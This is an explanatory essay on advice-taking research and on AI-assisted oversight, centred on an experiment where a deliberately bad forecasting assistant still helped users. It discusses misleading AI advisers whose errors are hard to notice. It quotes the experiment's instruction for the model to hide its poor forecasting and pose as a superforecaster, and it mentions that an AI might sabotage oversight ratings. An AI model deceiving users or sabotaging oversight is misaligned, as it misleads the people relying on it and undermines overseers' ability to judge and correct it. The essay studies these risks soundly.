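# Why flawed AI advice can still improve human judgment, and what that means for oversight

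## Advice, assisted oversight and what counts as an improvement

Advice taking means combining one's own judgment with someone else's. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for decades, mostly with simple numerical questions, and have found fairly consistently that people tend to become more accurate after consulting an adviser no better than themselves. The topic now also matters for artificial intelligence, because many people take advice from AI systems that sometimes get things wrong, and people who check the work of AI systems often use another AI to help.

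Advice can improve a person's judgment even when it is less accurate than her own first guess. For example, a woman guesses that a jar holds 80 coins, when it actually holds 100. Her adviser says 150, so she raises her guess to 101. Her first guess was off by 20 and the adviser's was off by 50, but her final answer is off by 1. Researchers call her the judge because she makes the final judgment. The adviser is the person or system whose opinion she sees before she makes it.

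She was also lucky. If the jar had held 70 coins, the same advice and the same adjustment would have increased her error from 10 to 31. Researchers need many judges and many questions to find out whether advice helps in general.

### The judge-adviser experiment

In the standard experiment, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995, the judge makes a first estimate, sees the adviser's estimate, and then makes a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. In a second round, the students saw each question again, along with their own first answer and one that a computer had drawn at random from 50 other students' estimates. They could use this advice however they liked in their final answer. Nobody told them the right dates, and they earned a small bonus for each final answer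 that was more accurate than average.

Researchers measure how far the judge moves with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For the coin jar this comes to (101 − 80) / (150 − 80) = 21/70, or 0.3. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it completely scores 1, and one who moves halfway to it scores 0.5. Most researchers cut the values off at 0 and 1, so a judge who moves away from the advice also scores 0.

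Yaniv's students had an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 were below 0.5. That is low, because the advisers were about as accurate as the judges (their average errors were 50 and 56 years). Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight was 0.44. Psychologists call this underweighting of advice egocentric discounting, and it is not limited to Yaniv's students. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. Individual answers vary a good deal, though, and tend to cluster at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1.

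Yaniv's explanation is that judges can recall the reasons behind their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's reasons. This is probably only part of the explanation. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, had German students estimate annual rainfall from a handful of equally precise measurements, and showed them how many measurements the adviser had. When both had the same number, the students still gave the advice a weight of only 0.44. When the students had no measurements and the adviser had at least one, copying the advice was the only sensible policy, but the average weight was 0.89.

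*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that discounting advice looks irrational only because the laboratory is so safe, and that the same people also have to live in a world where trusting too much can do them serious harm. This matters for oversight because discounting would also limit the damage a dishonest adviser can do, even though it wastes some of an honest adviser's help.

Despite the discounting, the average error of Yaniv's students fell from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv calculated that giving the advice 0.17 more weight on every question would have reduced the error by a further 3 to 6 percent, too little to tell apart from chance. Most of the improvement seems to have come from considering a second opinion at all, with the exact weight mattering much less.

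People treat AI advisers roughly as they treat human ones. In the forecasting task of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants chose pension portfolios with help from OpenAI's models of spring 2024. They mostly moved in the recommended direction but kept considerable weight on their first choice. The advice changed how much risk they took but did not detectably improve their returns for that risk. People's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to how they use the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than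 the human advisers, but gave about the same amounts in every group.

### Four kinds of flaw

An adviser can be flawed in several ways. Yaniv uses an old model from the psychology of measurement that separates two of them, a constant bias and a random error, which are added to the truth to give an estimate.

Noisy advice has errors that scatter in no fixed direction, say 30 too high on one question and 25 too low on the next. Over many questions, a judge who partly follows such advice cancels some of her own error against the adviser's. Biased advice leans the same way from case to case. If an adviser always overshoots by 30, a judge with a weight of 0.3 takes on 9 units of error every time, and no amount of repetition will wash it out. (It can still help her if her own guesses lean the other way.)

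Wrong advice on one case doesn't show that its source is unreliable. An assistant that gets 95 questions in 100 right still gives wrong advice on the other five. If the question is numerical, the judge can settle on a number between her own estimate and the wrong answer, but if it is whether a contract is valid or a proof is correct, she has to either accept the error or reject it.

The remaining kind is a misleading assistant, whose errors occur where they sway the user and are hard to notice. Someone may have designed it that way, or the tendency may have developed in training. Suppose an ordinary assistant and a misleading one each make 10 errors in 100 answers. Users might catch five of the ordinary assistant's errors and miss five, but catch only one of the misleading assistant's and miss nine. An accuracy test would not reveal this difference, because both assistants are 90 percent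 accurate.

A result about one kind of flaw does not carry over to another, even when the advice looks the same on the screen. In Yaniv's third study, 76 students saw advice that a computer had made by adding or subtracting between 15 and 75 years from their own first estimates, half the time toward the truth and half the time away from it. They gave this advice about as much weight as students had given real advice in the first study, but their average error fell only from 65.6 years to 63.4, which is not a significant gain. The advice contained no second person's knowledge, so the students had little to gain from it.

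Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, summarize decades of results by saying that advice improves accuracy when it is an "independent benevolent opinion". An adviser who shares the judge's errors is not independent, and an assistant that misleads is not benevolent in its effects, even if nobody intended harm. Judges can't be relied on to discount such advice. Bailey and colleagues found that the best predictor of the weight judges gave advice was what they had heard about the adviser's quality. Judges moved 48 percent of the way toward advisers with a good description and 32 percent toward advisers with a poor one, so a misleading adviser with a good reputation would get more weight than one with a poor reputation.

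### Improved, compared with what?

A judge can misuse advice by accepting it when it is wrong (overreliance) or rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured both in teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams dropped a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7 percent of the time, and missed 3.9 percent of their chances to be corrected. But when several AI advisers gave the same wrong answer, the teams abandoned correct answers more than 10 percent of the time.

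To avoid both mistakes, a person needs discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats having this ability and acting on it as the core of appropriate reliance. Discrimination differs from a general readiness to follow advice, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a model from signal detection theory to separate the two. Final accuracy alone cannot separate them because, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out, the same gain can come from following advice more often or from telling good advice from bad.

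A made-up example shows how a single score can hide differences between reviewers. Two reviewers are each right 60 percent of the time, both when they work alone and when they reject the assistant's answer and use their own judgment. The trusting reviewer accepts half of all advice without looking at it closely. The careful reviewer never accepts a wrong answer, but her caution leads her to accept only 5 in 16 of the right ones.

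| Correct answers out of 100 | Assistant right 80 times | Assistant right 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer, no advice | 60 | 60 |
| Assistant alone | 80 | 40 |
| Trusting reviewer with assistant | 70 | 50 |
| Careful reviewer with assistant | 70 | 65 |

The reviewers' scores were indistinguishable when they used the better assistant, but the trusting reviewer would have scored higher with no help than with the worse assistant.

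The table also shows why "the advice improved her judgment" is incomplete unless it says what the comparison is. With the worse assistant, the careful reviewer scores 65, which is better than the 60 she scores without advice but worse than the 70 she would score with the better assistant. She also beats the worse assistant alone by a wide margin, so this is a case of complementary performance, in which a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. With the better assistant she gets more answers right, but the complementary performance disappears because that assistant alone would score 80.

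Real experiments show the same split. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. A company can therefore accurately cite this literature to say that AI assistance works, and its critic can accurately cite it to say that the human makes the AI's results worse. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and people with AI advice can even do worse than people without it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points in the condition without stakes.

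### Why overseers need help, and why the helper may not be independent

An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. Developers rely on overseers' ratings to train and test AI systems. If overseers cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, training rewards answers for looking good. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), describes the proposed remedy of using AI to help people judge AI output. The study calls this amplified oversight. Others call it scalable oversight, and the plain term is assisted oversight.

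Sometimes the overseer lacks the expertise to judge an AI's answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists audited AI answers to hard physics problems, and the organizers had to match each problem to a physicist from the right subfield. The auditors also could not rely on comparing the AI's answers with the official solutions, because some of those solutions were wrong and some problems lacked a condition needed to solve them.

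In other settings the overseer has the expertise but lacks the time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responded. Court attorneys there have about four minutes to check a file of some 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements. Of 188 cases the court had approved, 4 percent had defects that should have stopped the judgment entirely. The files came from debt collectors rather than an AI, but someone reviewing long AI-written documents is in much the same position. In a controlled test, law students with an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages were 6.0 percent more accurate than students without it.

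The helper is usually built much like the system it helps to check, so it may make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance with four options and evenly spread errors. Larger and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, so better helpers may be less independent. Picking a helper from another developer seems to solve only part of the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 models from five families and found that mixing families made errors less correlated but did not remove the shared blind spot.

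*Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) argues that people draw confidence from agreement even when the opinions were not independent, and can end up more confident in their less accurate judgments. An overseer who sees an AI's answer and an AI helper's approval of it is seeing this kind of agreement. She also seldom finds out later who was right, which may matter a great deal. A re-analysis of 74 earlier studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that AI explanations were associated with better joint human–AI performance when participants learned the outcomes, and with worse performance when they did not.

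In oversight, the first question is whether a human judges better with an AI helper than without it, including on cases where the helper is wrong. Even if an AI alone scores higher than an assisted human, that isn't enough reason to drop the human, because computing the score requires an answer key, and overseers are most needed where there is none. Jain and colleagues add that a capable AI might sabotage the rating process, in which case its good test record is no reason to leave it in charge.

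It is still unclear how advice helps a judge when its content is wrong. A wrong number might cancel part of her own error or give her a rough idea of how large the answer should be. A wrong argument might lead her to think again, or break the problem into pieces she can check herself. It is also unclear whether any of these benefits remain when the source is misleading, with errors that fall where she is least likely to look.

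## A forecasting assistant built to be wrong that still helped

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave people an AI assistant instructed to forecast badly, and its users still made smaller errors on average than a comparison group. The researchers recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 991 after excluding those who failed an attention check or never used their chatbot. On November 21, 2023, each participant forecast six numbers, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December and what a dollar would cost in rubles at the end of the year. Participants earned $5, and three drawn at random from the ten most accurate won another $100.

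The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots, all with the same ChatGPT-like interface. Participants had to send at least one message, and after that they could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked.

The good assistant ran on GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that was then two weeks old. It was instructed to act as a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It was supposed to start from base rates (what usually happens in similar cases), adjust for the details of the case, give arguments on both sides and state how uncertain it was.

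The bad assistant ran on the same model with roughly the opposite instructions. It had to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, argue only for that position and admit no uncertainty. It also had to hide all this and "try to convince people you are actually a superforecaster". Every forecast had to come with a number and an argument. Neither assistant had access to current values, because the model's training data ended in April 2023 and neither could use the internet.

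The control group got DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model, with instructions to be helpful but give no forecasts, so nobody in the experiment worked without AI. The researchers worried that people with no chatbot would rush through the questions, which would make the assistants look better than they were. As a result, the experiment can't show whether the bad assistant's users did better than they would have alone. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge this, and think it unlikely that the assistants did harm overall, but their data don't rule it out.

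An error of 1,000 is large for a stock index but small for a count of flights, so the researchers divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on the same question. A score of 0.5 means an error half that standard deviation, and lower scores are better. They also limited the influence of the most extreme answers. Their registered plan applied part of this step only to the control group, but they extended it to all participants because extreme answers would otherwise have made the groups differ by up to three orders of magnitude on some questions.

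The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24 percent lower) and 0.64 with the bad one (28 percent lower). The researchers had predicted that the good assistant would help more, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

### Which questions the bad assistant helped with

Schoenegger and colleagues call the bad assistant "noisy" in the published paper, but "biased", their term in the first version, fits better. When the researchers asked both assistants the six questions directly, the bad one's forecasts were too high every time. They had instructed it to make extreme forecasts without specifying a direction, but a forecast of a price or a count can be too high by any amount and too low by at most 100 percent. The good assistant's forecasts were closer on every question and too low on five of the six.

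| Question | Error, control group | Error, good assistant's users | Error, bad assistant's users | Good assistant's own forecast | Bad assistant's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 6% too low | 13% too high |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 20% too high | 471% too high |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 49% too low | 57% too high |
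| Commercial flights worldwide | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4% too low | 46% too high |
| AI papers posted in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 55% too low | 322% too high |
| Rubles per dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 15% too low | 70% too high |
| Average of all six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | | |
| Average without bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 | | |

The bad assistant's users did better than the control group on five of the six questions, though the difference on migrants was tiny, and did worse on the ruble. About nine-tenths of their total gain came from the questions on bitcoin, the Dow and flights. On the other three, their average error was 0.64, compared with 0.69 for the control group and 0.39 for the good assistant's users.

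On the Dow and flights questions, the bad assistant's users even did better than the good assistant's users, although the good assistant's own forecasts were much closer. Most of this advantage came from the bad assistant's users giving fewer answers with the maximum error that the scoring allowed. This may be because an assistant that always gives a number and never expresses doubt prevents more absurd answers than one that hedges.

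The scoring also favored any assistant that kept users from giving absurd answers. If the bad assistant's users roughly followed its forecast for flights, they lost only 0.03 points for being 46 percent too high. That could happen if wild answers in the control group had made the unit of error very large.

The strangest question asked for the bitcoin network's hash rate, the number of computations its computers make each second, counted in trillions. Many participants seem to have confused this with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The bad assistant's users were less than half as likely as the others to give an answer that looked like the price, and their median forecast was five orders of magnitude higher. Schoenegger and colleagues say they are unsure of the exact mechanism, but an assistant that exaggerates is useful when most people's answers are far too low.

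The good assistant's own bitcoin forecast was about half the true value, which is at least the right order of magnitude. Yet its users did no better than the control group, so many of them probably never asked for that number or didn't use it. The assistant may also have given different answers in real conversations. In the experiment for *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, some participants with access to AI advice didn't seek it when it took an extra step, and others tried to get it and failed. Schoenegger and colleagues didn't collect a first forecast before the chat, so the weight of advice can't be calculated for their participants.

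Without the bitcoin question, the results look more like what the researchers had expected. Both assistants' users did better than the control group with or without the question, but the good assistant's users did significantly better than the bad assistant's only when it was dropped (0.40 against 0.47, p = 0.024). This analysis was exploratory, because the researchers chose which question to drop after seeing the results.

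A larger problem is that there were only six questions. With 991 participants, the averages for those six are precise, but they are weak evidence of how another six would have turned out. In another exploratory analysis, which left out the bitcoin question, the bad assistant helped significantly less on "harder" questions. But the control group had rated only two questions as hard, and one of them was bitcoin. The result therefore depends on the one remaining hard question, about migrants, where the bad assistant's forecast was nearly six times the true number.

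The researchers had also expected less skilled forecasters to benefit more, but found no sign of this with either assistant. They measured skill with only three short questions, so they could not identify consistently excellent forecasters.

### A better average and a worse median

People often combine many forecasts by taking the median, because a few absurd answers barely affect it. The bad assistant seems to have helped mainly by preventing absurd answers, which does little to improve a median. It also pushed everyone else's answers upward, which could make the median noticeably less accurate.

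For example, five people forecast a number that turns out to be 100. Without advice they say 90, 95, 100, 105 and 10,000, so their average error is 1,984, but the median forecast is exactly right. With advice from an assistant that exaggerates, they say 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150. Their average error falls to 40, but the median forecast is now also off by 40.

Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. Without the bitcoin question, the median error score was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the bad one. The bad assistant's users had improved on average, but as a crowd they were almost twice as far off as the control group. The paper presents these scores as the accuracy of each group's median forecast. Its description of the calculation could also mean the median of the individual errors, in which case the typical user of the bad assistant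 also did worse than the typical person in the control group.

Including the bitcoin question reverses the order, with 0.55 for the control group, 0.52 for the good assistant and 0.41 for the bad one. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that their data give no clear picture of how AI assistance affects crowds. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites the experiment less carefully, as showing that "human superforecasting accuracy improves by 23%" without any loss of diversity. The 23 percent comes from the first version of Schoenegger's paper, the participants were ordinary members of an online panel, and the researchers had called themselves largely agnostic about the effect on crowds.

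The effect on crowds matters more if people get the same errors from different AI systems. Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. All three models tended to overestimate how likely events were.

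Spiro then looked for signs that such errors had already spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Metaculus's crowd forecasts shifted toward what the models would have said, but their movement toward the truth explained this. The result is only weakly reassuring, because the test had just a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after February 1, 2023, when few forecasters can have been using ChatGPT for long. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the site's median would hide the influence of a minority who copied AI answers.

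### Four explanations for the gain

One explanation is that the bad assistant may have given people true facts along with its false conclusions. It had to make reasonable-sounding arguments for its forecasts, and it ran on a capable model that could presumably explain what the Dow Jones Transportation Average was and estimate roughly how many planes fly in a day.

A narrower explanation is that users gained only a sense of scale, such as whether an answer should be in the thousands or the millions, which they could get even from a number that is 57 percent too high.

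The third explanation is induced deliberation, in which discussing a question makes people think harder about it, even if the other side is wrong. Schoenegger and colleagues partly favor this explanation, suggesting that a main factor could be the back-and-forth with a model that will discuss numbers and uncertainty, and the deliberation this may cause. In the first version of their paper, they gave more credit to the model's own reasoning ability.

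Finally, people with a more interesting chatbot may have been more engaged and spent more time and effort on the task. This explanation differs from deliberation because it doesn't require anything in the conversation to improve their reasoning. A game or a larger payment might have had the same effect.

The comparison with the control group cannot separate these explanations, because the control chatbot was weaker, gave no forecasts and had no instructions about how to forecast. Any of these differences could have produced the gain. The researchers tried to equalize engagement by making everyone send a message, but a chatbot that refuses to forecast gives people little reason to send a second one. They also excluded 161 people, or 14 percent, after assigning them to groups, mainly for reasons connected to how they used the chatbot. If the people excluded from the control group differed from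 those excluded from the other two, the groups were no longer quite comparable.

The comparison between the two assistants is cleaner because they shared a model and an interface, both gave numbers, and only their instructions differed. It tests whether the quality of the advice matters, and it seems to when the bitcoin question is excluded. But the instructions changed several things at once, including the forecasts, the arguments and the expressions of doubt, so it's hard to say which of them mattered.

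The results for individual questions favor a sense of scale, in my reading of the table's numbers the best fit for bitcoin and flights.

On the migrants and ruble questions, the bad assistant's users gained almost nothing on one and lost ground on the other. This suggests that deliberation or engagement alone doesn't explain their gains elsewhere, but it doesn't prove it. The conversation might have improved their thinking on every question, and a bad enough forecast might then have cancelled the benefit. The AI papers question also fits no simple pattern, since the bad assistant's forecast was more than four times the true number and its users still did better than the control group.

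A better test would add a group with no AI, a group whose strong model discusses the questions but never gives a number, and a group that sees only a number. It would also record a first forecast from everyone.

### People forecasting with AI since 2025

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), also criticizes the study for not isolating the mechanism behind the gain.

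AI forecasters have improved a great deal since 2023 and are now about level with the best people. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professionals led the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against superforecasters' predictions from 2024.

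Two studies from 2026 include the human-only group that Schoenegger and colleagues lacked. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026), teams of four or five baseball fans discussed upcoming games in a chat room and predicted who would win and by how much. In half the trials, an AI agent joined the chat, searched the internet for relevant facts and shared them without recommending a forecast. The agent reduced the teams' error by 25 percent, and the share of winners they picked correctly rose from 60.0 to 76.4 percent.

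This supports the partial-information explanation, since the agent's job was to supply facts. It also counts somewhat against the engagement explanation, because people sent 0.66 messages a minute with or without the agent. In one conversation, a forecasting team doubted the San Francisco Giants because of their pitching. The agent pointed out that the Giants' pitcher had done well recently, and the forecasters predicted a narrow win for the Boston Red Sox, who won by two runs. The fact favored the losing side, but it seems to have kept the forecasters from predicting too large a win.

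The agent made no detectable difference when teams predicted the total number of runs. People were worse at this task to begin with, and may not have known how to use the facts. Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, which has a commercial interest in such agents, so an independent replication would be useful.

In a pilot reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), people in teams of three estimated the probabilities of real events, with or without AI. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 25. People without AI scored 14.7, and the AI models alone averaged 5.5.

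Scores among people with AI varied widely depending on how they used it. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 10.4. The nine who questioned the model and reasoned back and forth with it scored 3.8. The nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than people without AI and worse than answering 50 percent every time. Weighted by group size, the average score with AI was about 13.6, barely better than without it.

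These groups are small, and Ming sorted people into them after the fact, so the way people used the model may not have caused the differences. Those who reasoned with the model also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. Ming excluded one participant for a negative score, but an average of squares can't be negative, which points to an error somewhere in the data.

In something close to a test of deliberation, the pilot also gave a separate pool of 30 people a small model that withheld answers and asked questions to prompt their reasoning. Those who would otherwise have copied an answer scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI, so prompting them to think did not make up for the missing answer. The share of people who reasoned back and forth with the model was somewhat higher, at 30 percent instead of 21, and they scored 4.2. The comparison is rough because the people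 were different and the model was weaker. Users rated their satisfaction with this model at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

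## How errors cancel when a judge partly follows a worse adviser

Part of the benefit of advice is arithmetic. A judge who moves partway toward an adviser's number mixes the adviser's error with her own, and the two errors partly cancel unless they are closely correlated. She doesn't have to think harder or know which number is closer to the truth. This can work even when the adviser is much less accurate than she is, within limits that a short calculation gives.

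### The error of a compromise

Assume that neither the judge nor the adviser is biased, so that their errors scatter evenly around the truth. Call the typical size of the judge's error J and the typical size of the adviser's error A. ("Typical" here means the root mean square: square every error, take the average, then take the square root.) Let r be the correlation between their errors, and w the weight of advice. The error of the final estimate is then

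(1 − w) × judge's error + w × adviser's error

and squaring this and averaging over many questions gives

mean squared error = (1 − w)²J² + w²A² + 2w(1 − w)rJA

The J² term is what remains of the judge's own error. At a weight of 0.3, she keeps 70 percent of each error, which is 49 percent of each squared error. The A² term is what she takes over from the adviser, which at the same weight is only 9 percent of each squared error. The last term is zero if their errors are uncorrelated, and it raises the total if they tend to err in the same direction on the same questions.

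A small step toward a bad adviser makes a judge more accurate because errors are squared. A judge who moves 1 percent of the way toward the adviser's estimate removes about 2 percent of her own squared error and adds one ten-thousandth of the adviser's.

For example, suppose the judge's typical error is 10 and the adviser's is 20. The table gives the typical error of her final estimate.

| Weight of advice | Uncorrelated errors | Correlation of 0.25 | Correlation of 0.5 |
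|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the advice) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| 0.2 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.3 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| 0.4 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 11.2 | 12.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 (adopts the advice) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, equal weights make her worse, with an error of 11.2. A weight of 0.3 brings the error down to 9.2, and the best weight, 0.2, brings it down to 8.9. Any weight below 0.4 is better than ignoring the advice. (The break-even weight is always twice the best one, because the squared error is a parabola in w.)

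The general formula for the best weight is

best weight = (J² − rJA) / (J² + A² − 2rJA)

The best weight on the advice is above zero only if r, the correlation between the two errors, is smaller than J/A, the ratio of the judge's error to the adviser's. In the example the ratio is 0.5, so at a correlation of 0.5 the advice is useless at any weight. At higher correlations the judge would do best to move slightly away from the advice, because it mostly repeats her own error in exaggerated form.

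So a bad adviser helps only if its errors differ enough from the judge's. Spiro's correlations for forecasters give a rough idea of how often that holds. At a correlation of 0.3, the top of the usual range between humans, an adviser can be up to 3.3 times as inaccurate as the judge and still deserve a little weight. At 0.77, the figure for AI models, the limit is 1.3 times. If those figures carry over to other tasks, averaging one model's estimates with another's helps little unless the second model is nearly as accurate as the first.

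People have helped AI models in this way. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, asked 171 neuroscience experts and three versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, to tell real research abstracts from copies with altered results. The experts were slightly less accurate than the models but found different items difficult. A statistical formula combined their answers, giving more weight to more confident answers. Adding a human improved all seven possible teams of models.

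The researchers had avoided the best models available because combining judgments helps little when one partner is far better. For example, if a model's typical error is 2, a person's is 20, and their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for the person's judgment is 1 percent, which reduces the error only from 2 to 1.99. AI models have improved greatly since Llama 2, so people probably now contribute less to this kind of task.

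### Discounting as protection

The example also shows why discounting advice is safer than it looks. If their errors are uncorrelated, a judge who always gives the advice a weight of 0.3 gains from any adviser whose typical error is less than 2.4 times her own. If she weights both estimates equally, the limit falls to 1.7 times. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, express this second limit in squared error, where the adviser's can be up to three times the judge's.

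Their model also covers judges who misestimate their own accuracy. In the example, the adviser's average squared error is four times the judge's. If she thinks it is 12 times hers, she gives the advice a weight of 0.08 and her error is 9.4, which is still better than she would do alone. If she is wrong by the same factor in the other direction and thinks it is about 1.3 times hers, she gives the advice a weight of 0.43 and her error rises to 10.3. As long as the errors are uncorrelated, too much modesty can make her do worse than she would alone, but no amount of overconfidence can.

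Discounting advice leaves the judge less accurate than she could be when the adviser is the better of the two. Suppose the judge's typical error is 20 and the adviser's is 10. A weight of 0.3 on the advice reduces her error to 14.3, but equal weights would reduce it to 11.2 and the best weight, 0.8, to 8.9. Discounting also protects less against a worse adviser when the errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.25, the break-even weight in the original example falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and most studies find average weights above that.

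### Which side of the truth

On a single question, the errors in two estimates cancel only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this bracketing. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, illustrate it with a true value of 100. Estimates of 110 and 80 bracket that value, and their average of 95 is closer to the truth than either estimate.

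When the truth lies between the judge's estimate and the adviser's (bracketing), the adviser can be far off and still help. If the judge weights the two estimates equally, the average beats her own estimate as long as the adviser's error is less than three times hers. If she gives the adviser's estimate a weight of 0.3, the adviser's error can be up to 5.7 times hers, because she moves a shorter distance and is less likely to overshoot the truth by much.

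Without bracketing, when both estimates fall on the same side of the truth, a judge gains only from an adviser more accurate than she is. Advice from a less accurate one makes her estimate worse at any weight. If the truth is 100, the judge says 110 and the adviser says 130, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 moves her estimate to 116, and weighting the two equally moves it to 120.

If two people's errors were independent and unbiased, their estimates would bracket the truth, one too high and the other too low, on half of all questions. Real people seem to do so much less often. Herzog and Hertwig had 101 students in Basel date 40 events from the 16th to the 19th century, and two students' estimates bracketed the true date only 17.6 percent of the time. The students presumably shared many gaps in knowledge and misconceptions, so their errors were far from independent.

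Biases that point in opposite directions can also produce bracketing. This may partly explain why the bad assistant in Schoenegger's experiment helped with the bitcoin question.

### People choose more often than they average

The calculations so far assume that the judge gives the advice the same weight on every question, but real judges rarely do. In four experiments reported in *Strategies for revising judgment*, Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people chose one of the two estimates in close to half of all cases, averaged them in about a fifth, and used some other weight in the rest. Yaniv's first study found a similar spread. His students gave the advice a weight of 0.3 or less on 58 percent of their answers, 0.7 or more on 22 percent, and a weight in between on the remaining fifth.

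A judge's average weight on advice doesn't show whether she blends the two estimates or chooses between them. If a judge with an error of 10 adopts the worse adviser's number on a random 30 percent of questions and keeps her own on the rest, her average weight is 0.3 and her typical error is 13.8. A judge who moves 30 percent of the way every time has the same average weight but a typical error of 9.2. Errors don't cancel when the judge chooses, because each final answer contains either her whole error or the adviser's. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, therefore propose a model that estimates separately how often a judge rejects the advice, adopts it or settles somewhere in between.

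Choosing one number can be better than averaging for someone who knows when to do it. If errors follow the bell curve, a judge who could always pick the number closer to the truth would have a typical error of 7.8, lower than any fixed weight can achieve, but real judges are much worse at telling which number is closer. Soll and Larrick's model compares choosing with averaging using three quantities: how likely the judge is to recognize who is more accurate, how large the difference in accuracy is, and how much the two opinions overlap. Averaging was more accurate in most situations. Choosing was more accurate when one person was much better and it was easy to see who, especially if the two people also shared a bias. In their data, people who often averaged mostly did better than people who often chose.

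Bednarik and Schultze object that the model leaves out unequal weights, which people use in about a third of cases. By their calculations, weighting each opinion by its apparent accuracy usually beats choosing one opinion, even when the judge misjudges that accuracy. Simple averaging beats weighting only if the judge and adviser are about equally accurate or the difference is hard to see. They find that choosing does better mainly when the judge correctly sees that the adviser is better but badly underestimates by how much. People working with a very strong AI system could easily be in that position.

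People may not average more partly because they don't expect it to work. Larrick and Soll's experiments found that people commonly believe the average of two judges' estimates is no more accurate than the average judge, which is wrong if the estimates sometimes fall on opposite sides of the truth. But this can't be the whole explanation. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two estimates from others. Both groups received identical feedback about past accuracy, so having an opinion of one's own seems to be part of the problem.

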